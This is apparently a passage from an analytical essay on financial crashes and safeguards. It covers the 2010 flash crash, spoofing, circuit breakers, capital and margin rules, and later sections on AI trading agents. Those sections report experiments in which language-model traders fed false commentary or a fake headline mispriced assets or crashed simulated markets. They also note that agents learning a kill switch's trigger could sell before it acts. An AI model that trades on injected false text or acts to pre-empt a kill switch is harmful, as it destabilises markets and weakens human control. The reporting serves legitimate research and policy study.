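In the 2010 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but that their response to the selling had "exacerbated market volatility". They repeated this conclusion in a 2011 draft. In the 2017 abstract, they said only that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell.

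Most of the evidence stayed the same, so the newer wording does not clear the firms of blame. The 2010 draft had already reported that the firms traded as they always did. It had also argued that they could not have stopped the fall without changing their strategies dramatically, because they held so little compared with what investors were selling. The article still describes the sale of 2,000 contracts and the price drop that came with it, but no longer makes the causal claim. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that prices and holdings affect each other, so their regressions can't show which drove the other.

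The same trading habit can also do more harm when fewer orders are waiting. High-frequency traders are quick to take the last orders at a price before it moves. On 3 to 5 May they made 34 percent of all sales to waiting buyers, but 55 percent of the last hundred contracts sold before the best buying price dropped. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) conclude from such figures in *‘Flash Crash’* that these firms are not simply an electronic version of traditional market makers. In normal trading, about 500 contracts were waiting at the best price and many more just below it, so taking the last hundred moved the price by a tick. When barely a thousand were left at all prices combined on 6 May, a hundred contracts made up a tenth of those still waiting.

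### Broken links between markets

Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, two finance professors, put more weight on arbitrage. Arbitrageurs normally connect a large seller of E-minis to buyers of SPY and the underlying shares. If they stop, the seller can sell only to buyers in the E-mini market.

Menkveld (2017), in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*, treats gaps between prices for the same thing in different markets as a sign of trouble. He reports that these gaps became abnormally wide seconds before prices plunged, both between the E-mini and SPY and in the 31 shares that crashed hardest. For 3M, the price on BATS drifted away from prices on other exchanges just before the drop. Yueshen writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that the shares in which arbitrage first seemed to fail were also the first to crash.

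At the widest point, anyone could have bought the E-mini for over 1 percent less than buyers were offering for SPY. This trade normally earns a tiny fraction of a percent, yet the much larger profit went unclaimed. The company was still selling E-minis at the time, and Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that it therefore received between $98.6 million and $229.8 million less than it should have, or 2 to 6 percent of the sale's total value.

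Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive, which seems right. The timing supports their account, but arbitrageurs may have pulled out because they saw a crash coming, in which case the wide gaps were an early symptom. Their account must also fit the large purchases by opportunistic traders, who seem to have been doing arbitrage for much of the fall. The two are compatible if arbitrage worked until close to the end and then failed, as it had partway through the day on 19 October 1987.

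Fragmentation may also have mattered within the stock market, where the same share could trade on about a dozen exchanges and in private venues. In the CFA Institute's *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash*, Ananth Madhavan found that measures of fragmentation helped explain which securities had the most extreme price moves.

### The exchange's objection and a disputed warning signal

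The futures exchange denied that the mutual fund company was to blame. It argued that the order was a legitimate hedge, that it made up little more than 1 percent of the day's volume, and that over half of it traded while prices were rising.

The exchange's argument about volume is weak, because the algorithm relied on volume, which was misleading. The order was very large compared with what traders were willing to hold. It was the largest change in any trader's E-mini position so far that year, and more than 12 times the most that high-frequency traders and market makers combined held at any time over the four days. The exchange's argument about timing is stronger, since the company sold fastest during the recovery. But this doesn't rule out a role for the first 35,000 contracts, which used up much of the available buying before the plunge.

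Three other economists, David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara, looked for signs of danger earlier in the day. Their measure, VPIN, estimates how one-sided trading has been. They divide trading into blocks of equal volume and estimate how much of each came from eager buyers and how much from eager sellers. If buyers account for 3,000 contracts in a block of 10,000 and sellers for 7,000, the imbalance is 4,000, or 40 percent. VPIN is the average of this percentage over many recent blocks. When it is high, market makers are probably trading against people who know more than they do, which gives the market makers a reason to leave the market.

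Easley and colleagues found that VPIN was abnormally high for hours before the crash, and proposed it as a warning signal. Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko disputed this. They calculated that VPIN peaked after the crash, and that most of its apparent power to predict turbulence came from a mechanical link with trading volume and volatility, which are easier to observe directly. The result depends a good deal on how one infers which trades were initiated by sellers. Even if that inference were perfect, VPIN would need testing on other days, because it may also be high on many afternoons without a crash.

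### Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Sarao at the request of American prosecutors. Sarao traded E-minis on his own account from his parents' house in west London. He misled other traders by spoofing, or placing orders he intended to cancel. His program placed large sell orders slightly above the current price and moved them whenever the price moved, so they hardly ever traded. Other traders saw what looked like many sellers, the price dipped, and Sarao could profit.

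On 6 May Sarao ran the program for more than two hours. American authorities said that his orders were worth between about $170 million and $200 million, and at times made up over a fifth of all visible sell orders. They alleged that this contributed to the lopsided market in which the crash happened. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

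Sarao's guilty plea establishes that he deceived other traders, but not that he caused the crash. He switched the program off at about 2:40 p.m., before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used the same methods on many other days without a similar crash. Former SEC commissioner Joseph Grundfest later examined the market's orders with Eric Aldrich and Gregory Laughlin. They judged it highly unlikely that Sarao's spoofing had caused the crash, and attributed the crash to the state of the market and the clumsy execution of a large sale.

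The audit-trail study's data contain only completed trades, so Sarao's fake orders left almost no trace in them. The data also can't show when a high-frequency trader cancelled its genuine offers to buy. The study is therefore much better evidence of what these firms bought and sold than of whether they withdrew from the market.

### The rule that many firms shared

The largest sale in the flash crash of 6 May 2010 came from one company with one badly chosen setting, so the rule that many firms shared was a different one, a limit on how much they would hold.

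Such a limit is sensible for each firm, because a firm that holds at most a few hundred contracts can't lose much if it can sell them within seconds. But the most likely buyers at such short notice are other firms with similar limits. High-frequency traders and market makers together always held fewer than 6,000 contracts, a number the company sold in a little over two minutes. Once they reached their limits, they could only pass contracts to one another or compete with the company for the remaining buyers.

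This broadly matches the three-step claim, since each firm relied on a quick exit that was not available to all of them at once. The limits made the market fragile, but they did not produce the selling as portfolio insurance had. Most of the selling pressure came from traders without such limits. High-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts just before the pause, compared with 35,000 sold by the company and at least 45,000 by other fundamental sellers.

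Chicago's floor traders in 1987 had also resold nearly everything they bought, so the problem did not require computers. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* attributes the buyers' behaviour in 2010 to similar algorithms. This may be right, but the account records can't confirm it because they contain no code. Firms with quite different programs would also have acted alike if they all refused to hold more than a small position.

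The automatic shutdowns in the stock market fit the claim better. Each firm stopped trading when prices looked unreliable, assuming the market could do without it for a few minutes. As more firms stopped, prices looked even less reliable, which gave the others more reason to stop. Stop-loss orders were self-defeating in the same way, because each investor counted on finding a buyer near the trigger price while the orders added to the selling.

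The closest comparison is the company's earlier sale of as many contracts. High-frequency traders already kept their holdings small at that time, yet no crash followed. Holding limits may have been necessary for the crash on 6 May, but it also took a much faster sale and a market that was already short of buyers.

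## Safeguards added after the crashes and how they have performed

After each crash, regulators and exchanges wrote new rules to fix what they thought had gone wrong. The performance of those rules is another way to check explanations of the crashes. For example, if prices collapsed in 1987 because buyers had no time to organise, a pause in trading should help. The check is rough, because a badly designed rule can fail even when the explanation behind it is right.

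### Halting the whole market

The task force that investigated the 1987 crash recommended circuit breakers, which stop trading across the market once prices fall by a set amount. A halt gives potential buyers time to see what is for sale and find the money, and gives clearing houses time to collect margin. American exchanges adopted the idea in 1988, and other countries later copied it, according to Bloomberg's *Circuit Breakers*.

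The first full use of the circuit breakers, on 27 October 1997, was not encouraging. Trading stopped for half an hour after the Dow fell 350 points. When it resumed, the Dow lost another 200 points in about 25 minutes, which closed the market for the day. The Dow recovered more than half the loss the next day, so some of the late selling probably had little to do with what shares were worth.

The circuit breakers did not trigger during the flash crash because the Dow fell about 9 percent at its low, and the first threshold was 10 percent. Regulators then tightened the rules. According to Backpack Learn's *Circuit Breakers & Volatility Controls*, a fall of 7 or 13 percent in the S&P 500 now stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 percent stops it for the rest of the day.

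The S&P 500 fell far enough to trigger the 7 percent trading halt on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. It closed down 7.6 percent on the 9th, 9.5 percent on the 12th, 12 percent on the 16th and 5.2 percent on the 18th. Trading resumed in good order each time, and the index never reached the 13 percent threshold. But on three of the four days it closed lower than when trading halted. A pause attracts buyers only if they think prices have fallen too far, and that month the news kept getting worse. Backpack Learn takes the episode as proof that circuit breakers work, but the four days are consistent with halts that helped a little, did a little harm or made no difference.

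CFA Institute (2016) recommended trading halts only as a last resort, since they can stop prices from adjusting to important news. The best example in their favor is still the five-second pause in E-mini trading on 6 May 2010. Buyers had disappeared for reasons mostly unrelated to news, and the pause came too suddenly for anyone to sell ahead of it.

### Halting single shares

In response to the penny trades of 2010, exchanges began pausing trading in individual shares that June. Fortune's *Circuit breakers yes but how about the market breakers* (2010) describes an early case in which Citigroup was trading at around $3.80 when an order came in at $3.31. The exchange halted the stock and cancelled the trade. Because the halt came after the bad trade, a later system, limit up–limit down, blocks such trades in advance. It sets a band around each share's recent average price, 5 percent either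 way for most large companies. If a share stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes.

On Monday 24 August 2015, American shares dropped sharply at the opening after heavy losses in China. The bands prevented a repeat of the penny trades. They also produced nearly 1,300 halts in 471 securities, most of them exchange-traded funds. Market makers normally use arbitrage to keep such a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds. With many of those shares halted or not yet open, market makers couldn't tell what a fund was worth or hedge a purchase of it, so they traded less. At their lows, two funds that both track the S&P 500 were about 8 and 26 percent below their previous closing prices.

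The bands dealt with absurd prices but made it harder to trade one market against another, the link that Menkveld and Yueshen thought had failed in 2010. Halting one share does little harm while everything else trades normally, but when hundreds stop together, traders lose the prices they need to value the rest, much as they did when firms' automatic systems shut down in the flash crash.

### How an expected halt can hasten selling

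China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of January 2016. A 5 percent fall in the main index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day. As MIT Sloan recounts, the breaker tripped on two of its first four days and the authorities quickly abolished it. On the second of those days, 7 January, the index's fall reached 7 percent about two minutes after the first halt ended, and the whole trading day lasted less than half an hour.

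Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, explain how this can happen without any panic. Their model has optimists, who borrow to own extra shares, and pessimists, who own fewer:

1. The optimists can afford to borrow because they can sell as prices fall. During a halt they can't, so a further drop before trading resumes could ruin them.
2. As the price nears the threshold, they therefore sell shares to repay their loans before the halt arrives.
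3. The pessimists have to buy those shares, and will do so only at a price that reflects their gloomier view.
4. The price now reacts more strongly to each piece of bad news, which makes the halt more likely.

Economists call this the magnet effect. Suppose an index is one percentage point above the threshold and usually moves about 1 percent over the rest of the day. If prices follow a random walk, the chance of reaching the threshold is about 32 percent. If early selling doubles the usual move to 2 percent, the chance rises to about 62 percent. The prospect of a halt raises the feedback gain by increasing how much people sell for each further 1 percent fall, when the market is least able to absorb the sales.

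Chen and colleagues found support for the model in market data, including the prediction that trading surges near the threshold. The Chinese case also fits the model. Only two percentage points separated the two thresholds, compared with six in the United States, so anyone still holding shares after the first halt knew that a small further fall would lock them in until the next day. After the breaker was removed, the index closed 5 or 6 percent down on two more days that January, short of the 7 percent threshold.

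Two days are too few for a good comparison, though, and the same index had fallen more than 7 percent on several days in 2015 without a breaker. Investors also had another reason to sell early, because a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire on 8 January. The breaker probably sped up the falls, but Chinese shares kept dropping for the rest of the month without it.

A higher threshold would have helped, since the index had lost 5 percent or more on around ten days in the previous year. But it would not have removed the magnet effect, because investors can tell when the index is nearing any published threshold. An unpredictable halt would avoid that problem, but investors could then lose access to their money at any time.

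### Capital rules that remember bad years

In 2009 the Basel Committee added stressed VaR to its capital rules in response to the complaint that VaR is procyclical. Banks had to calculate VaR twice for their current positions, once from recent prices and once from a year of severe losses such as 2008, and hold capital against both.

Suppose volatility is 1 percent in calm markets and 3 percent both in the stressed year and in a new crisis. Leaving out the averaging that slows the real requirement, and setting the original rule's calm-market requirement at 1, capital for an unchanged position would be:

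| Basis of the requirement | Calm | Crisis | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent prices only | 1 | 3 | 200% |
| Recent prices plus a stressed year | 4 | 6 | 50% |
| A stressed year only | 3 | 3 | none |

The second rule makes the jump much smaller by requiring four times as much capital in calm markets. The drawback is that a bank with a fixed amount of capital can hold only a quarter as much as before, so it has less room to buy bonds or shares from customers who want to sell. Also, if every bank uses 2008 as its bad year, they will all regard whatever did well in 2008 as safe, and may all buy it.

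The committee's next change was to replace VaR with expected shortfall, the average loss on the days beyond the VaR threshold. Take a position that earns a little on most days and loses $50 million on one day in 200. Its 99% VaR shows no loss, because such days make up only half a percent of the total. Expected shortfall at the new level of 97.5% averages the worst 2.5 percent of days. If the other days in that group bring no losses, it comes to $10 million:

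(0.5% ÷ 2.5%) × $50 million = $10 million

Replacing 99% VaR with 97.5% expected shortfall removes a way of hiding rare, large losses, but it doesn't by itself weaken the feedback between volatility and forced selling. If returns follow the bell curve, 97.5% expected shortfall is 2.34 times the standard deviation, almost the same as the 2.33 for 99% VaR. Both double when volatility doubles, so a desk at its limit has to sell just as much as it would under VaR.

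Two other parts of the new rules do more. Banks must calculate expected shortfall from a stressed period, as in the last row of the table. They must also assume that some assets would take up to 120 trading days to sell rather than ten, which addresses the old assumption that banks can always find a buyer quickly. Moving from ten days to 120 multiplies the measured risk by about 3.5.

### Where the Basel rules stand

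Few large banks have started using the new measure. The European Union postponed its version to 1 January 2027, which the Council of the EU describes as the last delay the law allowed. In June 2026 the European Commission therefore softened the rules for three years with a multiplier that offsets increases in banks' capital requirements, according to The Brussels Times' *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks* (2026). The main reason was competition, and the commissioner for financial services said European banks had to be able to compete on equal terms, Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026) reports. The Commission was still working on permanent changes in early December, according to Wilkes's *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (2026).

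In Britain, most of the new rules apply from January 2027, but those for banks' own market risk models start in January 2028, according to HM Treasury. *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) pointed out that, as of May 2026, the American proposal had no deadline.

Even where the rules apply, banks can avoid expected shortfall by using the regulators' standard formula. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that Bank of Montreal and UBS both chose the formula. According to *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026), risk managers expect only a few trading desks to use internal models even after the latest revisions. The formula's fixed risk weights don't rise when volatility does, which is good for stability. But banks that once used similar models would then all use the same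 one, and any asset whose weight is too low would look attractive to all of them.

None of this governs the faster-moving limits that firms set for their own traders. The reforms changed the slowest part of the system most.

### Margin floors

Clearing houses can dampen margin calls in a similar way, by setting a minimum margin or by keeping past crises in the data their models use. If a model would lower margin to 5 percent in calm markets but the minimum is 8 percent, a later rise to 10 percent increases the requirement by a quarter rather than doubling it. Both methods require traders to tie up more collateral in quiet years.

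The Bank of England (2024) asked clearing houses how much they would raise initial margin in a hypothetical two-week shock. They expected to raise it by less than 5 percent, compared with a 40 percent rise worldwide in early 2020. The expected increase was small because the shock resembled recent crises that were already in their models' data. Without a margin floor, this protection against sharp increases will fade as those crises drop out of the data.

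Their customers had not realised this. The median margin projection by the banks and brokers that deal directly with clearing houses was nine times the clearing house's own. Overestimating was the safer error, but they had mostly assumed that margin would rise as it had in earlier crises, and after a long calm the same method could produce far too low an estimate.

### Announcing trades in advance

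If buyers mistake hedging for bad news, as in the theory of hidden hedging, an investor who has to sell for reasons unrelated to a share's value can benefit from announcing the size and time of the sale in advance. This practice is called sunshine trading. Leland and Rubinstein's firm tried it before 1987, but exchange rules hindered it.

Milder forms of announcing trades in advance are now routine. Stock exchanges publish the imbalance between buy and sell orders before the closing auction, and index providers announce changes days ahead, so everyone knows what index funds will have to trade. The United States Oil Fund publishes the dates on which it replaces expiring futures with later ones. The economist Hendrik Bessembinder and three colleagues examined trading records and found that the market was more liquid on those dates. Other traders mostly took the opposite side of the fund's trades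 instead of selling ahead of the fund to profit from them.

Those were scheduled trades in ordinary markets, where potential buyers had weeks to prepare. A portfolio insurer can't give weeks of notice because its sales depend on how prices move. In 1987, some traders knew roughly how much the insurers had left to sell and used that knowledge to sell first. Disclosure seems to work when buyers have enough time and money to respond, but nobody has yet tried it with large forced sales during a crash.

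### Asking firms how they would act together

No single firm can work out how much all firms would sell after a given fall in prices, but a central bank can ask them. The Bank of England did this in its system-wide exploratory scenario, which produced the margin estimates. The exercise began in June 2023 and was the first of its kind. About 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses took part.

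The Bank of England gave the firms ten days of invented market prices. In the scenario, a geopolitical shock raised gilt yields by 1.15 percentage points, corporate bonds fell sharply, and a mid-sized hedge fund defaulted. In the first round, each firm reported how the shock would affect it and what it would do. The Bank added up the answers and checked whether firms had predicted one another's behaviour. It then worsened the scenario to reflect their combined answers and asked how their plans would change.

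The clearest mismatch concerned repo, which is in effect a short-term loan secured on bonds. More than half of the fund managers thought they could borrow more this way in an emergency. The banks' answers implied that over a third of those managers had at least one fund that no participating bank would have lent more to. The banks had the money but didn't want more exposure to clients while a hedge fund was failing. Their caution was individually reasonable, as were the funds' plans if the banks stayed willing to lend.

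Corporate bonds came under the most pressure. Firms wanted to sell about £7.5 billion of the safer sterling bonds, in a market that normally trades about £1 billion a day. Banks would take roughly £4 billion onto their own books, with five banks accounting for 85 percent of that, and other buyers would be slow to arrive.

Gilts held up much better than in 2022. Pension schemes and funds sold about £4.7 billion, compared with £38 billion in three weeks of the real crisis. Lower leverage helped, as did a new requirement for leveraged gilt funds to hold enough collateral to survive a rise in yields of about 2.5 percentage points. The diagnosis of 2022 therefore looks right. But the banks would have bought only another £0.5 billion of long-dated gilts at the same dealing costs.

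The new buffers also shifted some forced selling from gilts to other assets. After meeting their collateral calls, the gilt funds asked pension schemes for an estimated £16.5 billion to refill their buffers immediately. Many schemes had left standing instructions to sell particular assets, including corporate bonds, at any price. Letting funds rebuild their buffers over several months would reduce these forced sales but leave the funds weaker if a second shock came.

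The Bank of England concluded that firms' collective actions would amplify the shock. It did not find that lower corporate bond prices would trigger significant further sales, so the selling would come in one large wave rather than a spiral in which each round of sales triggers another almost as large. The Bank also warned that many firms measure risk from recent data. Their risk limits could loosen together as past crises drop out of the data, then tighten together in the next crisis.

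These answers describe what managers expected to do, but in 1987 many managers departed from their formulas once following them became expensive. The results also soon became outdated. The exercise used positions from October 2023, when hedge funds were net lenders in the gilt repo market, but a year later they had borrowed about £50 billion. The Bank estimated that if banks cut that lending by 10 percent in a similar shock, the funds might sell up to another £5 billion of gilts, which would more than double the total and use up the banks' capacity to buy.

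### Kill switches for AI agents

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, wants to extend this work to AI. In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, Breeden (2026) said that AI agents could amplify volatility if they respond in similar ways to the same triggers. She raised the possibility of safeguards like circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also raised the option of building public policy aims into the agents' objectives. In September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, also called for an AI kill switch, according to *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026).

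The record of trading halts suggests two problems with the switch. Agents that learn what triggers it would have a reason to sell before it operates, as in the model of Chen and colleagues. The switch would also disable some agents that are buying, and their absence could deepen the fall, as the loss of index arbitrageurs did in 1987. Disabling only the faulty model would do less damage, but someone would have to identify that model within minutes.

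The Bank is also working with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) to study herding in simulations. The BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which agents built on large language models manage portfolios alongside agents that follow simple rules. The researchers want to find out what makes the agents' decisions more or less alike. The project was still running in late November, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), and had not published any results.

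There is some time to prepare. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee judged in November that financial firms still made only limited use of AI agents in the most important functions. In a survey published in October, 46 percent of responding firms had agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy.

Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that the Bank may base its next system-wide exercise on turmoil caused by AI, but has not decided. The current exercise, on private markets, runs into 2027. An exercise on AI would need a different method, because fund managers can describe what they would do in a crisis but may not know what their software would do. The Bank would have to run the AI agents themselves through the scenario, preferably all at the same time.

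## Experiments with simulated traders and AI traders

Researchers can't rerun October 1987 without portfolio insurance, but in a simulated market they can change how many traders follow a rule and keep everything else the same, including the random news. If crashes become more common when more traders follow the rule, its wider use must be the cause. However, the researchers also choose what the traders own and how far their sales move prices, so the same rule might be harmless in a market with different holdings or more buyers.

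### Lenders that react to volatility

*Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility* (Thurner, Farmer and Geanakoplos, 2009) simulates a market for a single asset whose true value never changes. Noise traders buy and sell roughly at random. Ten hedge funds buy when the price is below the true value, and buy more the further it falls, until they reach the maximum leverage their banks allow. Outside investors move money towards funds with good recent returns. A fund that loses nine-tenths of its starting capital closes, and a new one replaces it later.

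In simulations by Thurner and colleagues, funds that didn't borrow made the market slightly calmer because they always bought when the price fell. With a maximum leverage of 10, most price changes became smaller, but very large falls became much more common. After a 1 percent price drop, a fund at its leverage limit must sell about 1 percent of its holdings if the limit is 2, but about 9 percent if it is 10. In the crashes the researchers show, the noise traders were selling no more than usual.

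They then compared two lending policies. Under the first, maximum leverage was constant. Under the second, banks lowered it whenever the price had recently been volatile, so the limit was often tighter than under the first policy and never looser. More funds went bankrupt when every bank did this, at least for maximum leverage between 7 and 15, even though it would be prudent for one bank lending to one fund. Prices also became more volatile and moved further from the true value, because all the funds had to sell at the same time.

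To test how competition affects leverage, another run limited nine funds to leverage of 3 and gave the tenth a higher limit. The tenth earned better returns and attracted more money, which supports Khandani and Lo's point that funds gain by breaking an agreement to borrow less.

Thurner and colleagues note that the spiral would disappear if funds never sold into a falling market and failed funds gave their shares to the bank, which kept them. In a later simulation, *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III* (2026), leverage produced extreme price moves only when little else pulled the price back towards the asset's value. Leverage had almost no effect on the clustering of volatile periods, which the 2009 paper's title also attributes to it.

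### Raising the share of traders with VaR limits

Llacay and Peffer raised the proportion of traders with a VaR limit from zero to 100 percent in a simulated market, running it 50 times at each level with the same random numbers throughout. The market has 200 traders who compare the price with their own estimate of a share's value and 200 who follow trends. Each run lasts 4,000 steps, or about 16 years of trading days.

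When most traders had VaR limits, volatility and extreme price changes increased, and traders' profits became less consistent. Much of the increase came from a minority of runs with what Llacay and Peffer call VaR cycles. In one of these runs, the price followed almost the same path with and without VaR for the first 2,900 steps, until many traders reached their limits. Later, a round of forced sales lowered the price and raised measured volatility, which forced more sales. Once the big price moves were too old to count in the volatility estimate, traders rebuilt their positions and the cycle started again. Several of the sell-offs came about 20 steps apart, the same length as the window traders used to estimate volatility.

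VaR cycles were common when traders estimated volatility from only a few days of prices. They were much rarer when traders used more than about 23 days, and lengthening the period further made little difference. This supports Jorion's defence of the Basel capital rule, but not a defence of the faster-moving limits on trading desks.

Moderate limits were the most dangerous, because traders with very tight limits had little to sell and traders with very loose ones rarely had to sell. The limits that caused trouble were roughly 11 to 45 percent of the average portfolio's value, which is high for a one-day VaR (2.33 percent in the opening example).

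Llacay and Peffer also let traders lower their limits when volatility was above its long-run average. In the worst case, this raised volatility from about 30 to about 70 percent. Thurner and colleagues had found the same effect with leverage limits in a quite different model, so it probably doesn't depend on the details of either model. But both models have only one risky asset, so they assume the overlap in holdings that the bank data could not establish.

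### Do more capable AI models trade more alike?

More recent experiments use large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and can respond to a written description of a market. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured how similarly these models trade. Their co-authors include Andrew Lo, who also co-wrote the August 2007 study.

Seven models received the same 64 scenarios, which varied the gap between a share's price and its value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. Each model's five answers per scenario were averaged, and a straight line was fitted between the gap and the size of its trades. The residual is the part of a trade that the line does not explain. For example, if a model usually buys one share for every dollar of underpricing but buys 26 when the share is underpriced by $20, the residual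 is 6. Two models have correlated residuals if they tend to buy more than their own usual amount in the same scenarios.

Across the 21 possible pairs of the seven models, the residuals were more alike in pairs with higher average capability. Average capability and having the same developer together explained 48 percent of the variation in similarity between pairs when Ross and colleagues measured capability by people's votes on chatbot answers, and 58 percent when they used an exam of general knowledge and reasoning. Having the same developer made no clear difference, so buying models from several companies might not produce much variety.

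The pattern is less certain than it looks from the statistics, because the 21 pairs are not independent. Each model appears in six of them, so a single unusual model could shift more than a quarter of the data. Weaker models may also give more random answers, which would lower their correlations with other models. The stronger models would then look more alike even if they shared no particular bias.

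The residuals aren't necessarily mistakes either. A model that buys more because analysts are optimistic may be using the information sensibly, and two good models might well do so in the same scenarios. Ross and colleagues acknowledge this and call the residuals "non-corrective" rather than errors.

### The part of an error that more traders cannot remove

If traders' errors are independent, they tend to cancel out, so the average error of a large group is close to zero. Ross and colleagues use a formula for correlated errors. Suppose there are N traders, each trader's error has variance σ², and the correlation between any two traders' errors is ρ.

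The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus a covariance for each trader paired with each other trader. There are N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing a sum by N divides its variance by N², so:

variance of the average error = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] ÷ N²

= σ²/N + ρσ² − ρσ²/N

= (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks towards zero as traders join, but the second doesn't depend on N, so the variance can't fall below it. Ross and colleagues used the 64 scenarios to estimate a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a minimum of 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48.

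| Number of traders | Variance if errors were independent | Variance with the estimated correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.0105 | 0.0155 |
| 8 | 0.0026 | 0.0114 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.010 |

With this correlation, even an unlimited number of AI traders would cancel errors only about as well as two independent ones.

Using different models can lower the floor, but only partly. Ross and colleagues divide each residual into a part shared within a family of models, a part shared by all traders, and a part unique to the trader. Suppose these make up 30, 20 and 50 percent of the variance. If everyone uses one family, the floor is 50 percent of a single trader's variance. If the traders split evenly between two families, it drops to 35 percent, and with very many families it approaches 20 percent. The part shared by all traders can come from their situation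 rather than their models. In the simulated market, it came mainly from all the AI traders starting with the same portfolio, so that they ran out of cash or shares at about the same time.

The formula is correct for any group with these correlations, but it doesn't explain crashes, because it treats the correlation as fixed and leaves out the loop in which falling prices cause more selling.

### Accurate signals and false commentary

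Ross and colleagues also ran a simulated market in which they replaced random traders with AI traders a few at a time. The share's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through, and fell to 90 at the two-thirds mark. Each run used only one of three models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite.

The more AI traders there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. In a market with only AI traders, the average pricing error was 1.33 for Gemini, 1.69 for Haiku and 2.10 for Sonnet. This ranking matched how strongly each model traded on a given gap between price and value. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, had the largest error. The improvement in pricing with more AI traders is unsurprising, because each one received an estimate of the true value and only had to trade towards it.

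In the next experiment, every AI trader also received eight pieces of commentary per round. In the control runs, the commentary was mixed and harmless. In the other runs, all eight pieces claimed that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high and told the traders to use a lower figure. This false commentary made the pricing error in a market of only AI traders five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Every AI order moved the price towards its true value when the commentary was harmless, but only 68 percent of Gemini's orders, 54 percent of Haiku's and 42 percent of Sonnet's did so when it was false.

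A large error was almost built into this test, because if every trader accepted the commentary, the price would settle about 20 to 23 percent below the true value, whatever model they used. The experiment is good evidence that these models can rely too heavily on text they are given. It is weaker evidence for the title's claim about better models, because the traders all received the same false information and would have made similar mistakes even if their reasoning was otherwise very different. Each setting was also run only three times.

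The market's design doesn't capture the danger of adding more traders. The price responds to the average order per trader, so doubling the number of traders doesn't increase the selling pressure. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), the price responds to the total of all orders. Each AI agent holds 300 shares, reviews them every four minutes, and follows decisions that the researchers recorded from real language models. After a fake headline, agents based on one of the models crashed the market in 2 percent of runs with 100 agents, 30 percent with 150, 92 percent with 200, and every run with 300 or more.

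The number of agents needed to cause a crash rose roughly in proportion to the market's depth. It also depended on the agents' timing. When each agent had its own interval of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13 percent of runs, while 600 did so in 97 percent.

### A run on a fund

Investors in a mutual fund may have reason to withdraw their money simply because others are withdrawing theirs. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a European Central Bank bulletin, tested two kinds of AI in this situation. A very weak fund fails whatever its investors do, a very strong one survives even if they all leave, and a fund in between survives only if enough of them stay.

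The first kind of AI was Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program tries actions and keeps a running score of how well each has worked. The Q-learning investors all withdrew, even from strong funds. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too.

In an invented example, withdrawing always pays 1. Staying invested pays 2 nine times out of ten and nothing if there is a default, so it pays 1.8 on average. Suppose the program's score for staying starts at 1.8 and moves halfway towards each new result. After one default, the score drops to 0.9. Withdrawing now looks better, so the program withdraws and rarely gets the good results that would correct its score. *Ex Machina* (2026), the full working paper, shows that the excessive withdrawals depend on this risk of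 default.

The second kind of trader was a language model. These models never withdrew from strong funds. When a fund was of medium strength, some withdrew and others stayed, although all had the same instructions. Economic theory allows two outcomes for such funds, either everyone staying or everyone leaving, and in their written reasoning the models made different predictions about what the others would do.

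Anand and colleagues then gave each language model its own slightly inaccurate reading of the fund's strength. The models' decisions became more similar even though their information now differed, because the readings gave them a basis for choosing between two outcomes that had seemed equally plausible. The Q-learning investors ignored the readings and kept withdrawing.

The Q-learning result shows that programs can cause a run without communicating or intending to. But a firm that tested such a program on strong funds would see it withdraw for no reason and be unlikely to use it. The language models' behaviour would be harder to detect in advance, because testing one copy would not reveal how a group of copies would split.

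### Following the crowd

Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, studied herding, where traders ignore what they know and copy others. The two Federal Reserve economists repeated a 2009 experiment on 32 financial professionals, using four language models in place of the professionals.

An asset that starts at 50 may turn out to be worth 0 or 100. Each informed trader gets a private signal, white for good news or blue for bad, which is right 70 percent of the time. Traders also see the current price and everyone's earlier trades. In one version, everyone knows there has been news. In the other, only the informed traders know, so the price reacts too slowly to their trades and copying the crowd can be profitable.

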